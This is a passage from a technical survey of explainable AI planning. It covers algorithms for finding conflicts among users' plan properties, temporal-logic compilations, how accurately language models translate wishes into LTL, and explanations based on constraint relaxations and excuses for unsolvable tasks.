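Pruning takes longer if T1 has used the road between L1 and L2 instead, which rules out property 3. Properties 1, 2 and 4 may each still be achievable within the remaining budget, and no plan found so far satisfies all three. No such plan exists, but hmax cannot show this because it estimates each property separately. The search must continue until one of the three becomes impossible or no longer fits the budget. The remaining two are then both in {1,2}, {2,4} or {1,3,4}, and the search can prune the state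 if it has already found a plan that satisfies that set.

A more informed version also estimates the cost of groups of facts and learns new groups from dead ends. It can prune more states, but whenever it backs out of a dead end, it may need to learn a separate reason for each way of improving on the sets found so far. This extra work made it slower overall.

The second 2020 paper gives a faulty rule for turning maximal solvable sets into conflicts. The error affects the final step but not pruning with hmax, which compares sets of properties directly.

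### Why the best method depends on the number of properties

Both new methods solved many more of the 1,517 competition tasks than the earlier ones:

| Method | Bound 0.25 | Bound 0.5 | Bound 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening with dead-end learning | 1,026 | 690 | 522 |
| One symbolic search | 1,152 | 866 | 729 |
| One explicit search with hmax | 1,189 | 917 | 745 |
| One explicit search with learned groups of facts | 1,123 | 751 | 573 |

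At the 0.75 bound, explicit search with hmax solved 223 more tasks than the earlier methods, and symbolic search solved 207 more. The paper's text gives smaller gains of 165 and 149. These match the first paper's total of 580, a figure from before Eifler and colleagues fixed a bug in the program.

The two leading methods have close totals but did well in different domains. At the 0.75 bound, symbolic search alone had the highest coverage in 18 domains, and explicit search with hmax in 17.

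Symbolic search was clearly ahead on a second set of benchmarks, which had 1,600 tasks from four domains. Each task had the original goals as hard goals and between one and ten properties about how the plan achieves them, such as which roads it uses. At the tightest bound, symbolic search solved 1,533 tasks, explicit search with hmax solved 1,287, and the best earlier method solved 901.

The likely reason is that the two methods have different bottlenecks. Symbolic search handles large numbers of states efficiently but then has to test the combinations of properties one by one. Ten properties have at most 1,024 combinations, which take little time to test, but 25 have more than 33 million, which take a long time even if each test is very fast. Explicit search reads the feasible combinations off the states it reaches, so it doesn't have to test each combination. But it has to process those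 states individually, which is slow when there are many.

Even with few properties, explicit search sometimes solved more tasks than symbolic search. In the Rovers domain at the loosest bound, explicit search with learned groups of facts solved 398 of 400 tasks, while symbolic search solved 352. According to the first 2020 paper, every pair of properties conflicts in this domain, and dead-end learning finds such conflicts quite effectively.

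In her thesis, Eifler recommends symbolic search for up to about 15 properties and explicit search for more. She also tried other estimates in place of hmax, including one that solves simplified versions of the task in advance. With this estimate, the search solved 719 of the 1,443 tasks at the 0.75 bound, compared with 699 with hmax. Explicit search without pruning still solved 685, while strengthening, which uses separate planner calls, solved 534. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from searching the states only once rather than from pruning.

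Both methods also find the largest feasible set of properties, so Eifler could compare them with planners built for that purpose. At the 0.75 bound, a symbolic planner published by Speck and Katz in 2021 solved 748 tasks, 29 more than her best method, but her methods solved more at the two tighter bounds. In practice, finding all the conflicts is about as hard as finding one plan that satisfies as many properties as possible. Both problems are still demanding, since planners can handle much larger tasks if they only need to find some plan.

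### Older methods from diagnosis and constraint solving

Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that the basic structure of weakening and strengthening is simple and has many predecessors. They trace searches for the border between solvable and unsolvable variants of a problem to work by Johan de Kleer in 1986 and Raymond Reiter in 1987. According to *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter and de Kleer used a theorem prover to test whether a hypothesis about a faulty system fitted the observations. Reiter's algorithm tries the most preferred hypotheses first, such as those with the fewest faults, and assumes more faults only if these fail. Weakening works in much the same way, with abandoned goals in place of faults.

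However, a failed test is more informative in Reiter's method, because the theorem prover can return a conflict that rules out other hypotheses as well as the one under test. A planner usually reports only that no plan exists, without identifying the goals responsible. Passing dead ends from one call to the next recovers some of this information, but each new combination of goals still needs its own test.

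Researchers in constraint solving have focused on reducing the number of tests. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* presents an algorithm that finds conflicts one by one and can stop at any time. The algorithm used fewer tests than MARCO, a leading method for the same problem, so it found more conflicts within the time limit. Its advantage is greatest when each test takes a long time, as in planning.

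In the thesis, Eifler instead focused on reducing the computation each test needs, because a single test can already be very hard and the aim was to find every conflict anyway. This can be combined with running fewer tests. Once the reachable states are in a decision diagram, running fewer tests makes little difference for ten properties, but it could matter for 25.

### Larger tasks and approximate conflicts

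Schmalz and colleagues still used the 2020 algorithms in 2026 to compute the conflicts for their version of the planning tool. Welt, Lodemann and colleagues also avoid testing every subset in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems* (2025), but they look for the smallest set of state variables whose removal makes an unsolvable task solvable. This shows what to change in the model, whereas a minimal conflict shows which of the user's wishes are incompatible.

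When a task is too large for the exact algorithms, a planner can compute approximate conflicts instead. In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations* (2024), Eifler, Fišer and colleagues did this with learned policies, which are rules that assign an action to each state. They trained a neural network policy for up to eight hours on each domain, then ran the explicit search only on plans that stay close to that policy. In the more successful version, a plan could depart from the policy at most r times. Increasing r makes the search slower but brings the results closer to the exact conflicts.

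This approximation never reports an infeasible combination as feasible, because if no plan satisfies the combination, no plan near the policy does either. But it may report a conflict when the only plans that satisfy the combination are too far from the policy, and a user could then give something up unnecessarily. An accurate answer to "why does the plan not do p?" is therefore "because you would have to give up q, or depart from the policy more than r times". The user can respond by raising r and waiting longer.

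An approximate conflict is not always part of a real one, although the paper also states that it is. If a truck can deliver a certain package whatever else it does, but no plan near the policy delivers it, the program would report delivering the package as a conflict by itself, even though it belongs to no real conflict.

A simpler approximation interrupts the ordinary explicit search when time runs out and computes conflicts from the sets found so far. It errs in the same direction. Eifler and colleagues compared the two approaches on 12 domains by measuring the share of all combinations for which each had found a plan. On tasks small enough for an exact answer, the interrupted search approached the correct share faster in nine domains.

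The policy was more useful on larger tasks. At the 0.75 bound, allowing a limited number of departures from it more than doubled the average share after 30 minutes in four domains, including Satellite and Storage, but there was no significant difference at the 0.5 bound. The correct share for these tasks is unknown, so the results show which approximation is better but not how many of the reported conflicts are real. The same is true of the largest tasks in a new domain based on unloading aircraft parts at Airbus. Those tasks are realistic in size but too large for the exact method.

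## Which user wishes can be expressed as plan properties?

The search algorithms only check which facts are true in a plan's final state. This is enough for "P0 is delivered", but not for properties about the route a truck takes.

Eifler and colleagues solve this by changing the task, not the algorithms. They add state variables that track whatever the property is about, so that one new fact is true at the end of a plan exactly when the plan has the property. That fact becomes a soft goal like any other. Planning researchers call this kind of rewriting a compilation.

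### Properties about which actions a plan uses

In the first 2020 paper, Eifler and colleagues compile what they call action-set properties. These properties use "and", "or" and "not" to combine conditions of the form "the plan contains at least one action from the set A".

"T0 does not use the road between L0 and L1" needs one set, A₁, which contains T0's drives along that road in either direction. The property is ¬A₁. "The same truck delivers P0 and P1" needs four sets. Here, A₁ and A₂ contain the actions by which T0 drops off P0 and P1, respectively, at their destinations, and A₃ and A₄ contain the same actions for T1. The property is (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₃ ∧ A₄).

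The compilation has three parts:

1. Each set gets a flag that starts as false. Any action from the set turns it to true, and nothing turns it back.
2. Once all the hard goals are true, the planner may take a special switch action, which ends the planning phase and starts an evaluation phase.
3. In the evaluation phase, further special actions work out each formula from the flags and store the result as a fact.

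The evaluation has to wait until after the switch, when the answer can no longer change, because "T0 has not used this road" is true at the start of every plan and may become false with the next drive. The planning phases of the new task correspond one to one to the plans of the original task, so the compilation neither adds nor removes plans.

Eifler and colleagues tried this on a task with three packages and six properties about roads and shared trucks. The task had seven minimal conflicts, each among three properties. A user who wants to avoid a road with heavy traffic learns that a single truck then could not deliver all the packages. This answer combines two of the six properties, "P1 and P2 travel together" and "P0 and P2 travel together", because "all in one truck" was not itself a property.

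### Properties about order

The flags record whether an action happened, but not when or how often, so they cannot express "P0 is delivered before P1". For such wishes, the second 2020 paper by Eifler and colleagues uses linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe sequences of states. It adds four main operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- *next* φ: φ is true in the following state.
- *eventually* φ: φ is true now or in some later state.
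- *always* φ: φ is true now and in every later state.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ is true at some point, and φ is true in every state before that.

Logicians usually apply these formulas to infinite sequences, but plans end, so Eifler and colleagues use a version for finite sequences called LTLf. The difference occasionally affects whether a formula can be satisfied. For example, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, describe a condition that must be true now and, whenever it is true, must be false one step later and true again two steps later. An infinite sequence can satisfy this by alternating forever, but no finite sequence can, because every "true" requires another two steps later.

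In the truck task, P0 has to go to L4 and P1 to L0. "P0 is delivered before P1" becomes:

¬at(P1, L0) *until* at(P0, L4)

A program first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that processes the plan's states one at a time. Three automaton states are enough here. The automaton starts in "waiting" and stays there while neither package has arrived. It moves to "satisfied" if P0 arrives first or to "violated" if P1 does, and then remains in that state.

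The compilation then stores the automaton's current state in an extra state variable, which the planner must update after every action. The new goal fact is true if the automaton ends in an accepting state, which here means "satisfied". A plan therefore satisfies the property if it delivers only P0 but fails it if it delivers neither package. This makes no difference when both deliveries are hard goals, but it could surprise a user for whom they are optional.

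#### Why a violated property must not stop the search

Automata often have no "violated" state. If P1 arrives first, the automaton has no transition to take. The planner must continue anyway, because these properties are soft goals and delivering P1 first may be the only way to satisfy some of the others. If it abandoned the action sequence, as it could for a hard goal, it would miss feasible combinations and report conflicts that do not exist.

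Eifler and colleagues therefore complete each automaton by adding a state to handle every input it could not otherwise process, so the search can continue. They describe the added state as accepting. This must be a slip, because a plan that violated the property would then count as satisfying it.

#### What the logic covers

Formulas can also refer to actions if the task records the most recent action. "The plan uses an action from A₁" then becomes "eventually, an action from A₁ occurs", so LTLf can express every action-set property. It can also express all but one of the preference types in PDDL3, a version of the standard planning language that includes preferences.

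A formula can only mention facts and actions that the planning model contains, and it must be either true or false of a plan. A user who wants P0 delivered "as early as possible" has to choose a deadline, and the model has to represent time. "P0 arrives with at least 90% probability" does not describe a single sequence of states, so it has to be handled differently.

### A truck task with five properties

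The second 2020 paper also combines both kinds of property in its truck task. The first three are the same as before:

1. T1 uses the road between L0 and L4.
2. T0 does not use the road between L0 and L1.
3. T1 does not use the road between L1 and L2.
4. P1 is loaded only once.
5. P1 is delivered before P2.

The minimal conflicts are {1,3,4}, {2,3} and {3,4,5}. If a user asks why the plan does not deliver P1 before P2, the answer is the conflict {3,4,5}. Delivering P1 first would require either loading it more than once or letting T1 use the road between L1 and L2. Property 3 belongs to all three conflicts, so a user who lets T1 use that road can have all the other properties.

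The conflict {2,3} also appeared in the earlier example. Whether a set of properties is a minimal conflict depends only on that set and the plan space, so adding properties can create new conflicts but never changes the old ones.

### How the cost grows with the number of properties

Eifler and colleagues tested how many properties symbolic search could handle. They used four domains and made the tasks larger, because the new algorithms solved the old ones too easily. For each task they generated ten action-set properties and ten properties that only temporal logic can express. The temporal properties concerned the order of goals, how often the plan uses an action, and which facts are true at the same time. They then added the properties one by one.

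They first encoded the action-set properties both ways to see whether the more general temporal encoding was slower. Across all four domains and ten steps, the action-set encoding solved 266 cases and the temporal encoding 268. The action-set encoding was faster more often, but mostly by a moderate amount.

The properties that require temporal logic were much harder. The table shows how many tasks symbolic search solved with them:

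| Domain | 1 property | 3 properties | 4 properties | 5 properties | 10 properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| NoMystery (truck deliveries) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rovers | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| TPP (buying goods at markets) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Eifler and colleagues considered the analysis reasonably effective for up to four or five such properties. That seems optimistic for three of the domains, where only two tasks per domain were solved with four properties. But the tasks were deliberately difficult, and the choice of algorithm also matters. In Rovers, explicit search with learned groups of facts solved nine or ten tasks regardless of the number or kind of properties.

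### Who chooses the properties?

The conflicts cover only the listed properties, so omitting a property can make an answer misleading. Suppose nobody had thought of property 4 in the truck task. The only remaining conflict would be {2,3}, and a user who asked about delivering P1 before P2 would be told that this requires giving up nothing. But every plan that delivers them in that order while keeping T1 off the road between L1 and L2 loads P1 more than once, which would matter to the user if P1 is fragile.

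In Eifler and Hoffmann's planning tool, users choose the plan properties. Users who know LTLf can write formulas themselves. For other users, a domain expert can prepare templates such as "The road between … and … is used with truck …", and the user fills the gaps from menus. The expert can also restrict the choices, for example to pairs of places that a road connects. Users can add properties at any time, except in a simplified version for laypeople, which has a fixed list.

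The paper's example task has 11 properties: six deliveries, four action-set properties and one order property, "Package 0 is delivered before package 1". The task has ten minimal conflicts, and the order property is in none of them, so the user can add it to any feasible combination. Listing a property can therefore be useful even if it conflicts with nothing.

Both 2020 papers leave open how a program could choose the properties. The first raises the question of how to select properties that interest the user, and the second lists automatic identification as future work. The conversational tool by Fouilhé and colleagues suggests questions to the user, but bases them on goals already in the list. To add a new goal, the user must state a wish in ordinary language, which a language model translates into LTLf. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes "always not at(kid, store)". The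 user study did not test this translator, because Fouilhé and colleagues switched it off to give all participants the same task.

### How reliably can a program translate a wish?

Language models are good at translating wishes about the end state into formal goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six language models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of their company. More than half of the goals came from people with no experience of planning languages. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given planning model, and the correct response to these was to say so. The models handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, but each produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible wishes. A planning tool given such a goal would report real conflicts, but they would concern something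 the user had not asked for.

Temporal wishes are harder, partly because the program has to match the user's words to facts in the model. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this matching separately in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*. When sentences contained placeholders, as in "prop1 until prop2", the best system translated 95% to 100% of them correctly. When it also had to work out what the words referred to, such as that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" was the object `wine_glass`, accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. The matching should be easier in a task where the packages are called P0 and P1.

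In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 5,900 sentences with placeholders. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%, though newer models have come out since. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Many of the formulas were random and far more convoluted than "P0 before P1", with up to nine nested temporal operators. The figures therefore probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary wishes. On the simpler sentence patterns from English and colleagues, the two models scored 76% and 74%. But on sentences about coloured regions that a robot should visit or avoid, Claude's accuracy was only 48%.

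#### When the sentence itself is ambiguous

Some of the errors are largely due to ambiguous test sentences. Saha and colleagues examined the standard test sets and found sentences such as "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there". A strict reading forbids the robot from being at AP2 before it has been to AP1, while a looser reading allows it. The test sets consistently counted the looser reading as correct, which a system could learn from training examples but not from the sentence itself. In two of the test sets, they removed 31% of the entries because the two readings led to different formulas.

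The looser reading would not enforce the delivery order of packages. It turns "P0 before P1" into "eventually P0 is at L4, and from then on eventually P1 is at L0". Packages normally stay where the truck leaves them, so if P1 arrives first, it is still at L0 when P0 reaches L4. Every plan that ends with both packages delivered therefore satisfies the formula, whatever the order. The tool would report that the current plan already has the property and that the property conflicts with nothing.

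#### Catching mistranslations

One safeguard is to limit what the translator can produce. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to answer a fixed catalogue of questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and which one. A program then assembles the formula from the answers, much as Eifler and Hoffmann's templates do from menu choices. This always produces a valid formula, but wishes outside the catalogue need a different method.

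A translation can be a valid formula and still have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas for 93.7% of its test sentences, but only 27.8% of its translations had the intended meaning.

Saha and colleagues instead compare several translations of the same sentence. Their system uses several language models to generate formulas, converts the formulas into automata and computes sequences of events that satisfy some formulas but not others. Language models then check these sequences against the original sentence and revise the formulas. This improved accuracy on unambiguous test sentences by 8 to 18 percentage points over the previous best method. The system also translated sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. Of the 106 translations the researchers reviewed, 89 met a necessary condition for being correct.

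Bayat and colleagues leave the final check to the user. Their program translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and uses the formula only if the user approves the translation. They have not yet measured how many errors this catches. A user could easily approve the faulty version of "P0 before P1", because its translation sounds much like the original wish. An example plan in which P1 arrives first, like those Saha and colleagues' system generates for its own use, would probably make the mistake easier to see.

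## Why does a conflict exist, and what would remove it?

A minimal conflict shows users which of their desired properties clash, but not why. In the task with 13 units of fuel, the user learns that no plan delivers all of P0, P1 and P2. The conflict would look the same if the cause were a blocked road or a tight deadline instead of fuel, so a user who could easily add fuel might give up a delivery unnecessarily. Minimal corrections don't show the cause either, because they drop properties and leave limits such as fuel unchanged.

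In *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022) report the smallest constraint relaxations under which a conflict disappears. A constraint relaxation loosens a limit, for example by adding fuel or extending a deadline. For the three packages, the explanation would be how much fuel the trucks need to deliver them all.

### Loosening a limit until the conflict disappears

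A task T′ is a relaxed version of a task T if every plan for T is also a plan for T′:

Π(T) ⊆ Π(T′)

Adding fuel meets this condition, because every action in an old plan has at least as much fuel available as before. Widening a time window meets it too, because the wider window still allows each action in an old plan to happen at its original time.

The method starts from a finite list containing the original task and relaxed versions of it. The relaxation order records which tasks on the list relax which others. For a single resource, the order is a line from the original amount to the maximum. A time window can grow at either end, so some relaxed tasks are not comparable. For example, opening a window an hour earlier and closing it an hour later both relax the original task, but neither change includes the other.

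A task in this order is minimally relaxed for a conflict C if C is not a conflict in that task but is still a conflict in every less relaxed task. The explanation of C is the set of all tasks that are minimally relaxed for C.

In the paper's example, a rover can collect three samples, S0, S1 and S2, and must upload the data to a relay satellite. It starts with 7 out of 10 units of battery charge and can start an upload only between times 4 and 6. Samples S0 and S2 conflict. The upload window can be widened to open at any whole-number time from 0 to 4 and close at any from 6 to 10, which gives 25 versions of the task, including the original.

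Two of them are minimally relaxed for the conflict, one with the window [1,6] and the other with [4,7]. The rover can upload both samples if the window opens three time units earlier or closes one unit later. The window [3,7] also works, but it is not part of the explanation because [4,7] works without the earlier opening.

The conflict disappears in 22 of the 25 windows, namely those that contain [1,6] or [4,7]. It remains only in [4,6], [3,6] and [2,6].

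#### What happens to the other conflicts

Each smaller subset of a minimal conflict's properties is satisfied by some plan in the original task, and relaxing the task preserves that plan. A minimal conflict can therefore disappear only if some plan now satisfies all its properties together. If a change could also remove plans, a conflict might stop being minimal because one of its properties had become impossible by itself.

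A relaxation can still produce new minimal conflicts, each of which contains an old one. For example, a longer window might let the rover upload S0 and S2 but not all three samples, which would make {S0, S1, S2} a new minimal conflict. A user who wants all three samples needs to check the conflicts of the relaxed task before asking for a longer window.

#### What the explanation depends on

Someone has to decide in advance which limits can change and by how much, because Eifler and colleagues leave the automatic choice of relevant relaxations to future work. Some limits may be impossible to change, such as an upload window that depends on a satellite's orbit. In their experiments, each relaxation order varies only one resource or one time window. If removing a conflict required both more battery and a longer window, neither order would contain a solution. The definitions allow orders that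 combine several limits, but these contain many more tasks.

The model of time is also simple, with time passing in whole units and the rover performing one action at a time. Scheduling researchers have handled richer cases. *Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation* presents an algorithm that finds minimal relaxations of continuous limits without needing a list of possible values beforehand. It can also handle uncertain durations, and balances the risk of missing a requirement against the loss from weakening it. Its applications include deep-sea exploration and urban travel planning.

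When a conflict has several minimal relaxations, Eifler and colleagues report all of them without ranking them. Opening the window three units earlier may be easier to arrange than closing it one unit later, even though it is the larger change. *QUICKXPLAIN*, a method for constraint problems in general, uses the user's ranking of the constraints to choose which conflicts and relaxations to show.

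### How to avoid searching every relaxed task from scratch

The simplest way to compute these explanations is to find all the minimal conflicts of each relaxed task separately and then compare the lists. The paper's baseline does this with the explicit search from the second 2020 paper. That search prunes a state if it can show that no new combination of soft goals is reachable from there. For 25 versions of the rover task, the baseline runs 25 searches, although most of the plans are the same each time.

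Eifler and colleagues present two ways to reuse earlier results. Both start with the original task and move towards the more relaxed ones.

The first, Internal Constraint Reuse, passes on the sets of soft goals that earlier plans achieved. Those plans remain valid in every more relaxed task, so the next search starts with these sets and can prune more states from the beginning. If some plan achieves all the goals, the program can skip every more relaxed task, because none of them has any conflicts.

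The second, Search Space Reuse, also passes on the goal sets, but it keeps the states too. When a search reaches a state that the current limit does not allow, it stores the state in a frontier. For example, if the rover has 7 units of charge, a state that takes 8 units to reach goes into the frontier. When the limit rises to 8, the search continues from that state instead of starting over. However, it can prune a state only if the state is useless even in the most relaxed task, because otherwise it might discard a state that it needs later.

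#### The robot and the keys

The paper compares the methods on small maps where a robot has to visit certain places. Each move uses some of a resource. The robot has one unit of this resource in the original task and two in the relaxed task. One room holds n keys, which the robot can pick up without using any of the resource, and it needs all of them to use one passage. A search that enters this room may have to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of keys the robot could hold.

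On the first map, the robot should visit L1 and L2. With one unit it can reach L1, and with two it can also reach the key room. The baseline starts the second search with no record that L1 is reachable. When it gets to the key room, it treats L1 as a new goal that the robot might reach from there, so it tries every combination of keys. Both new methods have already recorded that L1 is reachable, so they prune the key room. They generate five states each, while the baseline generates 5 + 2 × 2ⁿ states for n keys, or 2,053 for ten keys.

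The second map shows how much extra search keeping the frontier can require. The only goal is L2, which the robot cannot reach with one unit. The method that reuses only goal sets detects this and never enters the key room. The frontier method has to prune by the higher limit of two units, under which L2 might be reachable through the key room, so it tries every combination. With ten keys it generates 2,049 states, while the other method generates four.

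Eifler and colleagues prove that both methods can be exponentially better than the baseline. They also prove that reusing only goal sets can be exponentially better than reusing the frontier as well, but they do not prove the reverse. Reusing the frontier avoids generating the same states again for each relaxed task.

### Why time windows and resources favour different methods

The experiments cover four domains with limited resources and three with time windows. Each task has up to five plan properties in addition to its original goals, all of them soft. A task counts as solved if the program finds the minimal conflicts of every relaxed version within two hours and 4 GB of memory.

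| Domain | Limit | Tasks | Baseline | Reusing goal sets | Reusing the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | resource | 40 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| NoMystery | resource | 50 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| Rovers | resource | 40 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| TPP | resource | 30 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| Parent's Afternoon | time | 72 | 35 | 37 | 53 |
| Rovers | time | 138 | 47 | 53 | 96 |
| Satellite | time | 198 | 123 | 130 | 144 |

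Reusing goal sets never solved fewer tasks than the baseline, and in NoMystery it solved twice as many. Reusing the frontier was much better in the domains with time windows, but worse than the baseline in three of the four resource domains. The paper's text mentions only two such domains, but its table shows three.

Eifler and colleagues attribute the pattern to the number of new states each relaxation adds. A slightly longer window gives an action only a few more possible starting times, and the other timed actions may rule out some of these. Most states are therefore unchanged, and the frontier method does not have to revisit them. An extra unit of fuel allows more actions and many new ways to order them, so there is more to explore and strong pruning matters more.

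The counts of explored states fit this explanation. With time windows, the frontier method explored more states than the other method in the first task but far fewer in the later ones. With resources, it caught up only after the limit rose considerably. The frontier method also ran out of memory in every resource domain except Blocksworld.

### Changing the initial state

A conflict can also be treated as a task that has no plan. If the deliveries of P0, P1 and P2 are all hard goals, the 13-unit task is unsolvable, so any method that explains why a task is unsolvable also explains the conflict.

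*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a formally verified program for certifying that a task with explicit time has no plan. Such a certificate gives users good reason to trust the answer "impossible", but it does not show what they could change to make a plan possible.

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) look for a small change to the initial state that would make a plan possible. Their example is a household robot that has to tidy the kitchen table but cannot get through a locked door. The robot can explain that it would have a plan if the door were unlocked, and a person can then unlock it. They also allow changes that add an object, because their own robot often failed to find a plan when its cameras had missed something on a table. Dropping goals would also make the task solvable, but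 they do not consider this a proper excuse.

Many excuses are possible, so the paper defines which ones are worth reporting. Suppose a robot in room 0 wants to enter room 1. The door to room 1 is locked and its key is in room 2. The door to room 2 is also locked, and its key is in room 1. The definitions work as follows:

- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving either one is enough.
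- A good excuse goes back to the underlying cause. "The door to room 1 should be unlocked" is not good, because the robot could unlock that door itself if its key were in room 0.
- A perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest cost, given a cost for each kind of change.

To find excuses, the program adds special actions that change the initial state and allows them only before the first ordinary action. It penalizes these actions so heavily that an optimal plan uses as few of them as possible. An ordinary planner can then find the excuse and the plan together.

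Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this on solvable tasks after deleting facts or objects from them. A fast planner found excuses for most of the delivery and rover tasks within seconds, though not always the lowest-cost ones. In one delivery task, the fast planner took a second to find an excuse with a cost of 5.5, while an optimal planner took 29 minutes to find one with a cost of 4.5. Crate-storage tasks were harder, and the two largest had no result within 30 minutes when facts had been deleted.

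An excuse identifies one specific thing to fix, even if nobody listed it in advance as a limit. Excuses are less suitable for fuel and deadlines, since Göbelbecker and colleagues left time and resources to future work. An excuse may also rule out plans that worked before. If a truck starts at L1 instead of L0, it may reach one package more easily but no longer have the fuel to fetch another. Properties that were compatible before could then conflict, which never happens when a constraint is relaxed.

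#### Changing the actions or the goals as well

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) allows changes to the actions and goals as well as the initial state. The user specifies a desired property of the plan in temporal logic, and the explanation is the smallest set of changes that lets some plan satisfy it. In the paper's example, a driver has to deliver meat to a butchery and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at a depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot. A single change, having the driver start at the depot, is enough.

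Gigante and colleagues also ask what would make every plan satisfy the wish. If the truck must always return to the depot after its deliveries, the user can add this requirement to the goal. This change removes plans instead of adding them, so it suits users who want to rule out an outcome. They show that finding such changes often has about the same computational complexity as finding a plan. Their paper is theoretical and leaves practical algorithms to later work.

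### The first subgoal that the plan cannot reach

Knowing which change would help does not always make clear why the task was impossible. Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) make this objection to excuses in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* and instead identify the first necessary step that fails. For example, a booking system refuses a user's request for one taxi for herself and three friends. Any plan would at some point have three passengers in the taxi, but a new city rule allows only two. The user probably did not know about the rule, so the explanation has to mention both the rule and the step it prevents.

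The method uses simplified versions of the task that leave out certain facts, such as which paths a rover can cross. Leaving out facts preserves all the plans and may add some, so these simplified versions are relaxed tasks too. The program works in three stages:

1. It starts with simplified versions in which a plan exists, and looks for the smallest set of missing facts that makes the task unsolvable again. These are the facts to tell the user.
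2. It takes a slightly simpler version that still has a plan, and works out which subgoals every plan in it must achieve, and in what order.
3. It tests these subgoals in order with the missing facts restored, and reports the first one that the plan cannot achieve.

In the paper's rover example, a mission controller asks why the rover does not collect a rock sample at P4 and a soil sample at P7. The rover cannot reach P4 because it cannot cross some of the terrain.

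The program does not need to know exactly which facts the user is missing. A preprint of the same work, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), compared explanations for a known and an unknown user in five domains. The explanations were equally short in four domains and almost equally short in the fifth.

Computing them can take a while because the program has to solve many planning tasks. It finished all 40 test tasks within the 100-minute limit, but the average time ranged from 8 seconds in one domain to 34 minutes in another.

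#### Do people prefer this kind of answer?

Sreedharan and colleagues showed online participants a dialogue about a delivery plan and asked them to choose an explanation for why an alternative was impossible. In the first study, 37 of 39 participants chose an explanation that named the unreachable subgoal, with or without an example of a failed plan. The other two chose a list of three failed plans.

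The second study compared three explanations: the subgoal, one failed plan, and both together. About 75% of roughly 60 participants chose an option that included the subgoal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three options included it, so random choices would have given 67%. The combination was the most popular option, at 44%. Both studies measured which explanation people liked, so they do not show whether anyone understood the problem better.

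#### Why the answer contains no numbers

In one test task, a rover had 33 units of energy and eight goals. The program found that the user needed to know about the energy limits and that the rover could not achieve two of the goals. It did not report how much more energy the rover would need. Eifler and colleagues point out that this is because the method leaves out whole state variables. A simplified task either includes the energy limit or ignores it, so the program never tries a limit of 34 or 35. Their own method does try higher limits, but it does not identify the step at which the original plan would fail.

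### Waypoints that every route must pass

*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies the idea of necessary subgoals to hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. In the paper's example, a rover moves between the cells of a 5 × 5 grid while its battery drains at a rate that depends on the cell. The rover starts in cell 11 and must collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14, then reach a base station in cell 25. Mountains and craters block some cells.

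The method first ignores the battery and lists every route up to a chosen length. It then computes the longest sequence of cells that all these routes visit in the same order. The cells in this sequence are the waypoints. Apart from the start and the base station, they are cells 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13 and 14. A second program then takes the battery into account and checks the waypoints in order. With 10 units of charge, the first waypoint the rover cannot reach is cell 13.

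A rough calculation shows why. The battery loses 1 unit per unit of time in flat cells, 2 in sampling cells and 3 on slopes. If crossing a cell takes one unit of time, the rover uses 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 8 of its 10 units to cross cells 11, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Cell 8 is another slope and needs 3 more, but only 2 are left.

The explanation is only that cell 13 is unreachable. Sarwar and Ray expect an engineer to look at the map and infer that the battery is too weak for the two slopes. The engineer could still get the remedy wrong. By the same calculation, 11 units would get the rover to cell 13, but it would need at least 16 to reach the base station. A constraint relaxation would give the figure of 16 directly.

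The waypoints also depend on the maximum route length. In a 6 × 6 warehouse, two of the six waypoints disappeared when the maximum rose from 12 moves to 17, because longer routes could avoid them. In two other systems, a nuclear reactor and a robot moving through a plane, the routes had only the start and the goal in common, so the explanation was only that the goal was unreachable, which the user already knew.

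Listing every route limits the method to small tasks. In the rover example, raising the maximum length from 12 to 20 increased the number of routes from 3 to 34,361 and the memory use from 7.5 MB to 472 MB. The computation still took less than four seconds.

A related method in Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), identifies the limits involved more directly. It writes the conditions along a possible route as linear constraints and looks for an irreducible infeasible set. Such a set has the same structure as a minimal conflict, but its members are conditions in the model instead of the user's wishes. The set explains why that particular route fails, and another route may fail for a different reason.

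## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

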